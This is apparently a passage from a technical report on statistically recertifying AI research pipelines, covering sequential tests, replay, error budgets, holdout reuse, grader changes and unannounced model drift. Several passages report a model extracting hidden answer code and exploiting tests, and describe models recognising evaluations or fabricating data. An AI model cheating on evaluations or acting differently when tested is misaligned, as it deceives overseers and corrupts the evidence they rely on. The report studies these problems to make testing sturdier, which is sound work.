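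These numbers also apply only if the new version is exactly as good as the old one. If it is really 2 points worse, it needs about 550 shared tasks instead of 198 to have an 80% chance of passing with a 5-point margin. If it is 2 points better, about 100 are enough.

A set of related tasks provides less information than the same number of independent ones. Suppose the reference tasks come in groups of five that use the same dataset, and the effects of a change on tasks in a group have a correlation of 0.2. The required number of tasks grows by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8, from 198 to about 360. The methods in *Beyond Point Estimates* handle clustered data of this kind.

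A test for each field is much weaker than the overall test. With 20 epidemiology tasks and 8% of outcomes differing, the smallest margin that gives 80% power is about 16 points. Running each version four times on each task would roughly halve that margin. Testing each field against a limit on losses can therefore detect a collapse like the one in the epidemiology example, but it can't rule out a loss of 5 points.

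### Stopping a test early

Stopping an ordinary test as soon as the answer seems clear is unsafe, because each additional check of the results gives a bad version another chance to pass by luck. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, accounts for a check after every run, so a certifier who wants to stop early can use it instead.

The test compares two possible success rates. For the invented pipeline, they could be 90%, which should pass, and 85%, which should not. Suppose the certifier accepts a 5% chance of passing the worse pipeline and a 20% chance of failing the better one. The test then works as follows:

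1. Start with a score of zero and put the tasks in random order.
2. After each success, add ln(0.85/0.90), or −0.057. After each failure, add ln(0.15/0.10), or 0.405. The score measures how much better a true rate of 85% explains the results than a rate of 90%.
3. Pass the pipeline if the score falls to ln(0.05/0.80), or −2.77. Fail it if the score rises to ln(0.95/0.20), or 1.56.
4. If the score is between these limits, run another task. Stop at a maximum number agreed in advance and call the result inconclusive.

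A pipeline that never fails would pass after 49 tasks. Each failure cancels about seven successes. By Wald's approximation, the test needs about 175 tasks on average if the true success rate is 90% and 110 if it is 85%, compared with about 280 for a fixed-size test. Some tests run much longer than average, so the maximum is necessary.

Research pipelines will save less time than these figures suggest. If a run takes two days, an operator will start many at once, and the next 50 may already be under way when the first 50 results arrive. Checking after every batch still saves some runs, but fewer than checking after every run.

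The inconclusive verdict is also useful in tests of fixed size. In Bhardwaj's scheme, an agent passes if the whole confidence interval for its success rate is at or above the threshold and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. With a threshold of 85%, the result for an agent that succeeds in 90% of its runs is inconclusive after 100 runs, but the agent passes after 200. The new version of the invented pipeline succeeded in 176 of 200 runs, which gives an interval of roughly 84% to 91%, so its result is also inconclusive.

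Bhardwaj sends inconclusive results to a person, who may release the agent anyway. A certificate needs a stricter default. The old configuration should stay in use until the new one passes, and extra tasks should count only if the original plan allowed for them. If the provider has already retired the old model, the certificate becomes provisional.

### The evidence for cheaper testing of agents

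Bhardwaj built these ideas into AgentAssay, an open-source tool released in March 2026. Its evaluation used 7,605 trials of five models in three scenarios (online shopping, customer support and code generation) and cost $227. Sequential tests stopped after an average of 22 trials, compared with 100 for the fixed-size test.

That figure is weak evidence about a pipeline that sometimes fails, because every agent in the comparison succeeded every time. The sequential test therefore reached its passing limit after the same number of trials in each repetition. No agent became worse, so the experiment could not show whether the faster test would have detected a decline. Experiments with deliberately introduced faults were still in preparation.

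In an example with a 90% threshold and a 10-point drop, Bhardwaj says a sequential test takes an average of 52 trials for an agent that still meets the threshold and 34 for one that has fallen to 80%. The report's formulas give about 54 in both cases. A fixed-size test of the same hypotheses needs about 102 trials, so the sequential test would realistically reduce the number of trials by closer to half than 78%.

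AgentAssay can also compare agents by their behaviour. It summarises each run as 14 numbers, covering things such as tool use, number of steps, output length and cost, and tests whether their averages differ between versions. This flagged changes in 86% of comparisons, while tests of success rates flagged none. But a change in behaviour is not necessarily harmful, since a better model may take fewer steps. A pipeline can also draw the wrong conclusion while writing the same amount of text. A flagged change is therefore a good reason to look more closely, but it is not enough to decide whether a version passes.

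AgentAssay's largest claimed saving, 100%, comes from analysing recordings of earlier runs instead of making new ones. A team can use recordings to check whether an agent broke a rule in the past or which tools the tests have covered, but it needs new runs to find out what a new model will do. Bhardwaj concedes that comparing two versions requires runs from both. Reusing stored results from the old version can still halve the number of new runs. If the pipeline uses the live web, however, running both versions in the same week is safer, because an old result may reflect a page or service that has since changed.

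Another proposal to reduce testing credits the new version with its predecessor's results, so the sequential test starts closer to a pass. Bhardwaj's guarantee then holds only if the two versions' success rates differ by no more than half the drop the test is meant to detect. A certifier cannot assume the rates are that close, because the test is supposed to determine whether they are.

AgentAssay has a single author, and its tasks were simple. The average answer ranged from 106 to 561 tokens depending on the model, while a research agent may work for days. The statistical methods are well established and will carry over to research, but the reported savings probably won't.

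### Replaying old runs after a code change

Recordings are more useful when only the code around the model changes. With Chronicle, a recording system by Chawla and Koul, a developer can choose which steps of a recorded run to rerun with new code, and the system supplies the recorded output for the rest. Chawla and Koul call this cut-point replay.

One of the six test cases is a trading agent. It received a request for a trade worth about $1,000 but treated the amount as a number of shares and sold 1,000 shares worth about $190,000. The replay takes the model's original order from the recording and runs the repaired trading tool live. If the repair works, the tool blocks the order.

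The replay tests rejected the faulty code in all six cases, and accepted the repaired code and harmless edits. A simpler test that took every step from the recording rejected the faulty code, the repaired code and the harmless edits, because it never ran the new code and so reproduced the original failure.

Chawla and Koul then made 192 altered copies of the repaired tools, each with one small error, such as a changed comparison sign. Cut-point replay caught 51. Another 110 were impossible to catch with these recordings, because the recorded input never reached the altered code or led to the same decision. The remaining 31 changed details that the tests did not check, such as a status label. None of the missed errors let the recorded unsafe action through, but a different input might have exposed some of them.

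A certifier could replay the recorded model decisions from 50 past studies through a research pipeline's new scaffold and investigate every change in a headline number. The studies should cover varied topics, since each recording tests only the paths through the scaffold that its input reaches.

A recorded reply is valid only if the model would still receive the same input. If a patched database tool returns 412 patients instead of 430, the recorded next step was based on the old number, so the pipeline has to run live from that step onward. Chronicle raises an error if a step occurs more or fewer times than in the recording, but it does not detect whether the same steps occur in a different order. It also doesn't capture parallel tool calls, which research agents may use heavily.

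The evidence is still limited because the six agents were small and purpose-built, each took only three steps, and a simulated model stood in for a real one. Replay looks like a good way to reject a faulty scaffold or tool before running a full comparison, but it can't replace that comparison.

### Running the tasks most likely to be affected

Another way to save runs is to test first the slices (groups of related tasks) that a change has probably harmed. CASPER, the slicing system by Muse and colleagues, also ranks slices for this purpose. They tested it on the 500 software repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified, using two model changes and two prompt changes.

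CASPER first reads the old version's logs and extracts ten measures of how the agent worked, such as the share of steps it spent on testing. It then searches for slices of 5 to 19 tasks on which the agent behaved similarly and mostly had the same outcome. After a change, the new version attempts one to four tasks from each slice. From these results and earlier changes, CASPER predicts which slices the agent now does worse on and lists them first.

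| Change | Success before | Success after | Slices that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Opus | 71.4% | 76.8% | 7 of 52 |
| Devstral Small 2 to Kimi K2 Thinking | 56.4% | 63.4% | 13 of 52 |
| New instructions for submitting the finished work | 56.4% | 50.6% | 28 of 52 |
| Tool calls in place of commands written as text | 37.8% | 62.4% | 12 of 60 |

The two prompt changes came from real revisions to the agent. One mostly reworded the instructions for submitting a finished repair and renamed the command for it, yet success fell by almost 6 points, more than run-to-run variation would normally explain.

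The counts of worse slices probably overstate the harm. Muse and colleagues called a slice worse if its failure rate rose at all, so one extra failure was enough. CASPER also tends to select slices on which the old version almost always succeeded or almost always failed. A slice with no failures can only stay the same or get worse, and some would get worse even if the old version were rerun.

CASPER did 8% to 34% better than a random order on a measure of how early the worse slices appeared when it used one task per slice, and 37% to 46% better when it used four. But using four tasks from each of the 52 slices takes 208 runs, about two fifths of the full set. The method also depends on measures specific to programming, including a comparison with the correct repair. A research version would need its own measures, perhaps the choice of statistical method or the number of sources read.

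A list like this is most useful for rejecting a bad version early. Passing the selected tasks does not show that a version meets the standard, because they do not represent the pipeline's ordinary work. A certifier also must not feed results into a sequential test in CASPER's order, because the likely failures would come first and could make the test reject a good version.

### Failures that must be very rare

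Some failures are serious enough to need their own limit. A pipeline that invents data in 3% of its studies could still meet an 85% standard, and a rise from 0% to 3% would usually pass a comparison with a 5-point margin. Zhou similarly recommends separate tests for each kind of risk, such as leaks of private data or harmful advice.

When a test finds no failures, the rule of three gives an approximate upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n. To support a claim that the pipeline invents data in fewer than 1% of studies, the certifier needs about 300 clean runs. The 200 reference tasks support only a limit of 1.5%, and a limit of 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs.

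Shorter tests can miss such faults. The monitor in Chen and colleagues' system flagged 2.4% of methods for possible cheating. At that rate, a test of 50 runs would contain no such case about 30% of the time.

A test plan that allows one failure needs about 475 runs to support the same 1% limit. The certifier has to choose between this plan and the one that allows no failures before testing starts, because adding runs only after a failure appears would make the test too lenient.

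The rule also assumes that graders notice every failure. If they detect only half of the cases of fabricated data, 300 runs with no detected failures support a limit of 2% rather than 1%. Graders should therefore trace the numbers in a report back to the files and tool outputs they came from. The certifier can estimate the detection rate by inserting fabricated results into some reports and counting how many the graders find.

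Repeating a few easy tasks until there are 300 clean runs would provide enough runs for the calculation but would not adequately test the pipeline. The agent is more likely to make things up when a download fails or a table lacks the column it needs, so the certifier should also create these situations deliberately. Failure rates from these stress tests don't describe ordinary use, so the two sets of results need separate limits.

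### Reference tasks for research

The statistics are only as informative as the tasks they are based on, and no single kind of task covers everything that can go wrong in a study. The examples below would suit a pipeline that produces computational studies.

| Kind of task | Example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Known result | Estimate a treatment effect from trial data that an independent team has already reanalysed | The model may remember the published answer |
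| Simulated data | Analyse artificial patient records in which the tester set the true effect to zero | Problems that occur only in messy real data |
| Planted error | Analyse a dataset with duplicated patients, or with weights in pounds labelled as kilograms | Errors that nobody thought to plant |
| Unpublished answer | Investigate a question that another team has answered but not yet published | Rare faults, because experts can supply and grade only a few such tasks |
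| Equivalent inputs | Repeat an analysis after shuffling the rows or converting the units | Errors that the pipeline makes every time |

Known results are the easiest test cases to collect, but published studies mostly report an effect, so a pipeline that always reported one would do well on them. The test set should therefore include studies that found no effect. The tester can also alter a study's data so that the correct answer differs from the published one. If the pipeline still reports the published effect, it is probably repeating a result from the model's training data.

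Tasks with planted errors should be matched with similar tasks without them, because a pipeline that found fault with every dataset would catch every planted error. The certifier should count both the errors the pipeline misses and its false alarms. These results need a separate limit, since the 85% standard concerns ordinary findings and most real datasets will not contain a planted error.

Test questions with unpublished answers come closest to real research, but they work only until the answers become public. The original team's answer may be wrong, or the pipeline may reach a different but defensible answer with another method, so experts should judge the reasoning as well as whether the two answers match.

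Equivalent inputs are useful because the certifier can test the pipeline without knowing the right answer. Bhardwaj suggests checks of this kind for agents, such as reordering the retrieved documents and confirming that the facts in the answer stay the same. In a research pipeline, converting weights from kilograms to pounds should change the size of a coefficient but not the conclusion. Because results also vary between identical runs, the certifier has to compare how often the conclusion changes across equivalent inputs with how often it changes when the same input is rerun.

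The tasks can also be so easy that every version solves all of them, as in AgentAssay's evaluation, and a worse pipeline will then pass any comparison. Bhardwaj proposes checking for this by damaging an agent on purpose, for example by deleting an instruction, removing a tool or substituting a weaker model. The certifier could do the same before the first revalidation. If the pipeline scores about as well without its statistics package as with it, the certifier needs harder tasks before relying on a pass.

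## Keeping the tests valid when revalidation is repeated

An operator who replaces the model every quarter and rewrites parts of the scaffold in between may need ten full comparisons within two years. Even if each comparison is sound, a bad pipeline can still get through the series. Small losses add up, and each comparison is another chance for a bad pipeline to pass by luck. Developers and models also become familiar with the reference tasks, and the graders change.

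### Small losses that add up

Suppose the invented pipeline succeeds 90% of the time, and the non-inferiority margin allows each new version to be up to 5 points worse than the one before. Ten approvals could then lower the success rate to 40%. That is the extreme case, because a version that is worse by the full margin has only a 5% chance of passing each time. But with 200 shared tasks, a version that is 2 points worse passes about 44% of the time. Approving it is not an error, since the loss is within the margin, but ten such approvals would lower the success rate to 70%.

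Statisticians call this bio-creep when it happens in drug trials, where each new drug may be compared with the last one approved. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, argue that the risk is greater for software because updates are quick and easy. They simulated diagnostic software whose maker keeps proposing new versions. A version was acceptable if neither its sensitivity (the share of ill patients it detects) nor its specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears) fell by more than 5 points, and at least one of them improved.

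The table shows the average final sensitivity under six approval policies. In the first scenario the proposals slowly got worse. In the second they improved for 15 rounds, then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement.

| Policy | Rule for approving a version | Slow decline | Rise and fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Never approve a change | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Blind | Approve every change | Not reported | 71.1% |
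| Reset | Compare with the last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Baseline | Compare with the first version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| BAC | Compare with every approved version, and limit the expected number of bad approvals | 77.8% | 79.9% |
| BABR | As BAC, but allow more approvals after proven improvements | 77.7% | 79.9% |

In the slow decline, each proposal lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating which measure fell. Each change looked like an acceptable trade, but every two changes lowered both measures by 1.25 points. Reset approved about nine such changes.

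Baseline prevented most of that decline but did badly in the second scenario, where it approved about 42 changes. Once the software had become much better than the original, a new proposal could be far worse than the version before it and still beat the original.

When the proposals are good, the stricter policies lower average sensitivity because they take longer to approve improvements. In another simulation, where each proposal was 4 points better than the version in use, average sensitivity over the whole period was 79.0% under Blind, 77.1% under Reset and 75.3% under BAC. The simulations supplied hundreds of new labelled cases in most rounds, far more than a research pipeline's certifier could obtain.

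The simplest remedy for a research pipeline is to compare each new version with both its predecessor and the original standard. The comparison with the predecessor catches a sudden drop, even in a pipeline that has improved well beyond its certified level. The comparison with the original standard limits the total loss. For the hypothetical pipeline, the certifier could allow a total loss of 5 points from the original 90%, however many changes the operator makes.

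If the provider has retired the original model, the certifier can use stored results from the same tasks. This comparison will probably need more tasks as the pipeline moves further from the original. If 12% of outcomes differ instead of 8%, a 5-point margin requires about 300 tasks instead of 198.

None of these policies works well if the relative quality of the versions keeps changing. In Feng and colleagues' simulation of that case, BAC ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, while the original version would have had 77.3%. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) warns that standard methods for controlling errors over a series of tests assume the same kind of data throughout. Research questions also change, and a version that is better on last year's questions may be worse on this year's. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts do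 a comprehensive analysis every couple of years and leave the updates in between to an automatic policy. Providers replace models so often that a research pipeline probably needs the comprehensive analysis every year.

### Chance passes that add up

If each test has a 5% chance of passing a version that is worse by the full margin, and the test errors are independent, an operator who submits ten such versions has a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of getting at least one through. Few operators will submit ten bad versions in a row by accident, but someone who keeps resubmitting small variants of a failed change comes close to doing so.

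To prevent this, the certifier can set an error budget, the total chance of a false pass it will accept over a series of tests. Each test gets a share of this budget, and the chance of any false pass is at most the sum of the shares. A smaller share makes a test harder to pass, so a good version needs more tasks to show that it is good. The table applies the sample-size formula to a 5-point margin, 80% power and outcomes that differ on 8% of shared tasks.

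| Error budget | Chance of a false pass per test | Tasks per test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 198 |
| 10% shared equally by five tests | 2% | 269 |
| 5% shared equally by ten tests | 0.5% | 374 |
| 5%, with each test using half of what remains | 2.5% at first, 0.005% by the tenth | 252 at first, about 720 by the tenth |

Equal shares work only if the certifier knows how many tests there will be. Giving each test half of the remaining budget works for any number, but the shares shrink so fast that later tests soon become impractical. Statisticians call this alpha-death, after the symbol for the chance of a false pass.

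Feng and colleagues limit errors within a moving window. Each test uses part of the error budget when it starts, and that part becomes available again when the test leaves the window. Their simulations allowed an expected 0.2 bad approvals in any window of 15 rounds. Their method, BABR, also adds to the budget when a version proves better than the previous benchmark. Other approvals add nothing, because otherwise a developer could build up budget by switching back and forth between two equally good versions.

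For the invented pipeline, a yearly budget of 10% for the risk of a false pass could cover four quarterly comparisons and one emergency comparison in reserve, at 2% each. Each comparison would need 269 tasks, though running the existing 200 tasks twice would also be enough if the two versions have similar success rates on each task. A failed test has to use up its 2% too, or the operator could repeat it without drawing on the budget.

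A moving window doesn't limit the total number of errors over the pipeline's life. An error budget also doesn't limit losses within the margin, so the certifier still needs the comparison with the original standard.

### Developers who learn the test

Every test result gives developers some information about the tasks. If they try 20 prompts and keep the one that scores best on the reference tasks, they are partly selecting for luck on those tasks, even if nobody cheats.

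Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how large the effect can be. They generated random data for a training set and a holdout set (data kept back for testing), each with 10,000 cases and 10,000 variables. None of the variables had any connection with the label to be predicted, so no classifier could be right more than half the time. They selected 500 variables that happened to correlate with the label in both sets and combined them into a classifier. Its accuracy appeared to be over 63% on the same holdout set that had helped to select the variables.

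Their remedy is the reusable holdout, which answers questions about the test data while revealing as little as possible. Applied to a pipeline, it would work roughly like this:

1. The operator measures a new version on open development tasks and reports a score, say 92%.
2. A program calculates the score on the certifier's secret tasks.
3. If the scores differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points, the program only confirms the operator's figure. It adds a little random noise to the threshold so that repeated questions cannot reveal exactly where it lies.
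4. If the scores differ by more, the program returns the secret score with some noise added and deducts one from a fixed allowance. When the allowance runs out, the certifier needs new tasks.

With this method, the random-data experiment no longer produced a misleading score. But the mathematical guarantee requires very large test sets. For ten questions, accuracy to within 5 points, 95% confidence and one allowed correction, the formula in the main theorem gives a holdout of about four million cases. Dwork and colleagues say the settings in the proof are not intended for direct use. They used looser settings in the experiment, which still had 10,000 cases. The guarantee also assumes that the cases are independent samples from one fixed source.

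With 200 tasks, a simpler way to limit what developers learn is to tell them only whether a version passed. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) and *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) both describe methods that give only yes-or-no answers. The second aims to make reuse possible with smaller test sets.

Dwork and colleagues showed that adapting to earlier answers can multiply the chance of a false pass by at most the number of answer sequences the developer could have received. Before the tenth test, nine pass-or-fail answers could form 512 sequences. If the certifier replaces the tasks after a second failure, at most one of the nine can be a failure, which leaves only ten possible sequences. A test with a 0.5% chance of a false pass on its first use then has at most a 5% chance on its tenth, however the developer adapts. Reporting exact scores would allow far more sequences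 and so weaken this bound.

If the certifier reports only whether a version passed, a developer whose version fails doesn't learn why. The operator therefore needs a separate set of development tasks with detailed results. Reporting a verdict for each field as well reveals more about the certification tasks, so they can be reused fewer times before they stop being a valid test.

### Models that know or recognise the test

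Contamination occurs when a reference task, or the study behind it, was in a model's training data. Private tasks are safer, but a pipeline that uses a hosted model sends them to the provider's computers at every test. The contract should therefore forbid the provider from training on them, although outsiders may be unable to check compliance. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), a page about a set of very hard mathematics problems, states that all but twelve are private. It also discloses that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to a subset of the problems. This access makes a high score by an OpenAI model harder to interpret, although it does not show that OpenAI trained on the problems.

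Answers can also leak during the test. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that in one task GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In other tasks, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

A certifier can look for contamination by adding newly written tasks. Suppose a new version scores 94% on the 200 old tasks and 84% on 50 new ones. The new tasks might be harder, so the certifier also runs the previous version, which scores 90% on the old tasks and 88% on the new ones. The new version has gained 4 points on the old tasks and lost 4 on the new ones. With so few new tasks, the 8-point difference between those changes is only about 1.8 standard errors, which justifies writing more tasks but does not prove contamination.

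Models can also recognise a test without knowing its answers. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models 746 records, some from tests and some from real conversations and coding sessions, and asked which were which. They measured the chance that a model rated a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model did best.

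The models were asked directly, so these scores are closer to an upper limit than to an estimate for ordinary use. The real records also came from public sources and included little research. But Li and colleagues report that fixed questions can understate a model's ability by up to 0.08, so a certifier shouldn't be reassured by a low score from one set of questions.

It is less clear whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues' finding that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. It also cites an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a model to behave differently in tests, which shows that the problem is possible. At least one outside evaluator has declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model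 seemed to recognise the evaluation. In a research pipeline, the risk is probably lowest for ordinary analyses and highest for tests of honesty, such as those that tempt an agent to invent missing data.

The certifier can reduce the risk that the pipeline recognises reference tasks by making them look like ordinary requests. They should arrive through the same queue, with the same format and vague wording as real requests. Before using them, the certifier could mix 50 reference tasks with 50 real requests and ask the model to tell them apart. The best protection is to have an independent team repeat a few randomly chosen findings from real work each month. If the team chooses them after the pipeline has finished, the pipeline has no special test to recognise.

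### Rotating and retiring tasks

Tasks become less reliable as tests with repeated use, so the certifier needs a log of when and how each one was used. The PIC/S draft already requires drug makers to record which test data they used, when and how many times.

The invented pipeline's certifier could replace 50 of the 200 tasks each quarter, so that no task stays in use for more than a year. The old and new versions would both run on the current set, so replacing tasks would not distort the comparison between them. But after a year no original tasks would remain, and the certifier could no longer compare the pipeline's new results with its original ones.

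A separate sealed set of tasks keeps the tests valid when revalidation is repeated. For example, the certifier could reserve 100 tasks for the annual renewal and never show the developers the results. If 8% of outcomes differ between the old and new pipelines, 100 tasks support a margin of about 7 points when run once and 5 points when run twice.

The certifier should remove some tasks from the set early, even sealed ones, for example because the answer has become public, a developer has seen the detailed results or the reference answer turns out to be wrong. It has to decide this before seeing how the new version performed. If it looks for faults only in tasks that the new version failed, it will remove more failures than successes and raise the score.

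Removing easy tasks lowers the measured success rate even if the pipeline hasn't changed. Suppose that every version solves the same 40 tasks, and the certifier drops them because they no longer distinguish good versions from bad. A score of 180 out of 200 becomes 140 out of 160, and the success rate falls from 90% to 87.5%. The tasks used to check the 85% standard must therefore include easy cases in their usual proportion.

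### When the scoring rule or answer key changes

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a result can depend on the scoring rule. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test used over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids.

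| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

All three figures come from the same runs, and METR considers none of them a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so it is not a neutral compromise.

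How the certifier counts cheating could also decide whether a research pipeline passes. Suppose the invented pipeline gets 176 of 200 tasks right legitimately, gets eight more right by copying from an answer file it should not have opened, and gets 16 wrong. If the certifier counts those eight as failures, the success rate is 88% and its lower bound is about 84%, which is below the standard. If the certifier counts them as successes or leaves them out, the rate is about 92% and the lower bound about 88%, so the pipeline passes.

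A certifier should count cheating runs as failures by default, because there will be no answer file in ordinary use. The certifier should set this rule in advance and report the number of cheating runs separately. Otherwise, a better cheating monitor could make a new version look worse than an old one that cheated just as often.

Reference answers can be wrong even when experts wrote and checked them. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. In the version released on 12 June, it addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12, which left 338.

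Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary of Epoch's posts, reports that scores rose while the models' rankings stayed broadly similar. If that is right, comparisons between models on the old version were still useful, but the models' absolute scores were too low. A certificate with a fixed standard of 85% is more vulnerable to this kind of error than a comparison of two pipeline versions. A wrong answer key can also favour a bad pipeline that makes the same mistake as the person who wrote the key.

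Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) said the new version showed a significant increase in AI's mathematical capabilities. Readers could easily attribute that increase to progress by the models, although correcting the problems had raised existing models' scores. Epoch reduced the confusion by publishing new scores for some earlier models.

### Comparing old and new graders

A certifier who changes a grader, a scoring rule or an answer key can measure the effect with a bridging study. The certifier scores the same stored outputs with the old and new versions, so any difference between the scores comes from the grading. The name comes from drug regulation, where regulators use bridging studies to help decide whether evidence about a drug still applies after a change.

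Suppose that a model grades the reports from the invented pipeline's reference tasks, and its provider is about to retire it. The old grader accepted 180 of the old version's 200 reports. A new grader accepts 172 of the new version's. It looks as if the pipeline has become 4 points worse, but the pipeline and the grader have both changed. The certifier therefore asks the new grader to score the old version's reports too:

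| Old version's reports | New grader accepts | New grader rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old grader accepts | 167 | 13 | 180 |
| Old grader rejects | 3 | 17 | 20 |
| Total | 170 | 30 | 200 |

The new grader accepts only 170 of the old reports, so it is stricter by 5 points. The formula for paired comparisons gives a standard error of about 2 points, so the true difference is probably between 1 and 9 points. Under the new grader, the number of accepted reports rose from 170 to 172, or 1 point. The pipeline still has to pass the non-inferiority test, but the apparent drop came from the change of grader.

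To find out which grader is right, the certifier gives the 16 disputed reports to experts without telling them which grader accepted which report. Suppose the experts accept four of the 13 reports that only the old grader accepted, and two of the three that only the new grader accepted. The new grader was then right about 11 of the 16. If both graders were right wherever they agreed, 173 of the 200 reports were sound, or 86.5%. The old grader's pass rate was therefore 3.5 percentage points too high, and the new grader's is 1.5 points too low.

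The correction can affect decisions the certifier has already made. If the certifier relied on the old grader's score of 180 out of 200 as evidence that the pipeline met the 85% standard, that evidence no longer holds, because the lower bound for the corrected score of 173 is about 82%. The pipeline then needs a new direct test.

Experts should also read some of the reports on which the graders agreed, because both graders may miss the same error. If experts check 40 of the 167 reports that both graders accepted and find no errors, up to about 7.5% of the 167 could still contain errors, by the rule of three.

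The graders may also disagree more about the new version's reports than about the old version's. A new model may write longer or more confident reports, and one grader may be more easily persuaded by them. While both graders are still available, each should score a sample of reports from each version. The certifier also has to keep the code, data and logs behind every stored report so that a new grader can check them.

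## Detecting changes the provider did not announce

All the tests described so far begin when someone reports a change. But a provider can alter a hosted model, or the system that serves it, without telling anyone. The model's name on the certificate stays the same, so the change does not trigger change control. To detect it, the operator has to run the same small test on the model at regular intervals and compare the answers with earlier ones.

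### Documented cases

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults from the summer of 2025. In one, starting on 5 August, some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer inputs and got worse answers. This affected about 0.8% of requests at first. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

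Two more faults followed on 25 and 26 August. A misconfiguration sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain Thai or Chinese characters. New code for choosing tokens exposed a compiler bug that could drop the most probable token. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden this bug until engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause.

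Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from normal variation and did not open an investigation until late that month. Its evaluations had not shown the decline users reported, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

The risk also depended on which platform a customer used. At its peak, the routing fault affected 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and less than 0.0004% on Google Cloud's Vertex AI. A certificate should therefore record the platform as well as the snapshot.

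A rare fault can affect most research runs and still be hard to detect. Suppose a run makes 500 model calls, each with an independent 0.8% chance of reaching a faulty server. The run has a 98% chance of at least one bad call. A test of 15 requests has only an 11% chance of reaching a faulty server, and one odd answer might not raise an alarm. In practice, the calls were not independent, because Anthropic's routing was "sticky" and follow-up requests tended to return to the same server. That would leave some runs unaffected and give others many bad answers.

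According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the problems of March and April 2026 affected Claude Code, the Claude Agent SDK (a toolkit for building agents) and Claude Cowork, but not the API. A pipeline that called the API from its own scaffold would not have been affected. Anthropic had told users about one of the causes, a lower default reasoning effort, in a dialog box. The memory bug went unannounced because nobody knew about it. It had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests, and Anthropic needed over a week to find the cause.

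Status pages give some warning, but often little detail. On 27 October 2026, OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) listed three affected API services. The first notice gave no cause, and the problem may have affected speed or availability rather than answer quality.

Some unannounced changes are deliberate. Chauvin and colleagues count three incidents in 2025 in which a modified system prompt reached users of xAI's chatbot Grok on the social network X. According to xAI, rogue employees caused two of the incidents and a bad update caused the third.

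The best-known early study, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had improved on some tasks and declined on others within a few months. But Chauvin and colleagues object that the study compared versions that were openly different. It is therefore weaker evidence of unannounced changes than people often assume. It shows how an upgrade can affect performance, but not that a provider secretly changed a fixed version.

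### Three ways to test for a change

Rerunning a benchmark every day is the obvious test, but it soon becomes expensive. The DailyBench project tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. The following methods are cheaper because they only check whether the model's output has changed, not whether it has become worse.

Model equality testing, which Gao, Liang and Guestrin introduced in a 2025 paper of that name, compares samples of text. As Chauvin and colleagues ran it, the test works like this:

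1. Send 25 prompts ten times each at temperature 1, and keep up to 50 tokens of every answer.
2. Do the same again later.
3. Measure how similar the answers to each prompt are by counting the positions at which they differ.
4. Add the average similarity within the old sample to the average within the new one, and subtract twice the average similarity between the samples.

Suppose two answers from the same sample agree at 40% of positions on average, but an old and a new answer agree at only 30%. The test statistic is 0.40 + 0.40 − 2 × 0.30 = 0.20. An unchanged model would give a value close to zero. To decide whether 0.20 is unusual, the tester compares it with values calculated from pairs of samples from an unchanged model.

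Log probability tracking uses more detailed information. Some APIs return not only the chosen token but also the logarithm of the probability of each of the 5 to 20 likeliest tokens. Because these values fluctuate, the method compares averages:

1. Send the single letter "x" several times, ask for one token of output each time, and save the log probabilities.
2. Do the same later. If a token is missing from one reply, use the lowest value in that reply.
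3. Calculate each token's average in the old and new samples, and take the absolute difference.
4. Average these differences over all the tokens to get a score, S.
5. Pool the replies, divide them at random into two new groups and recalculate S. Repeat this many times.

The last step is a permutation test. Suppose one token's average moves from −0.50 to −0.62 and another's from −1.20 to −1.05. The absolute differences are 0.12 and 0.15, and their mean, S, is 0.135. If eight of 1,000 random divisions give a score at least as large, the p-value is 0.008, and the model has probably changed.

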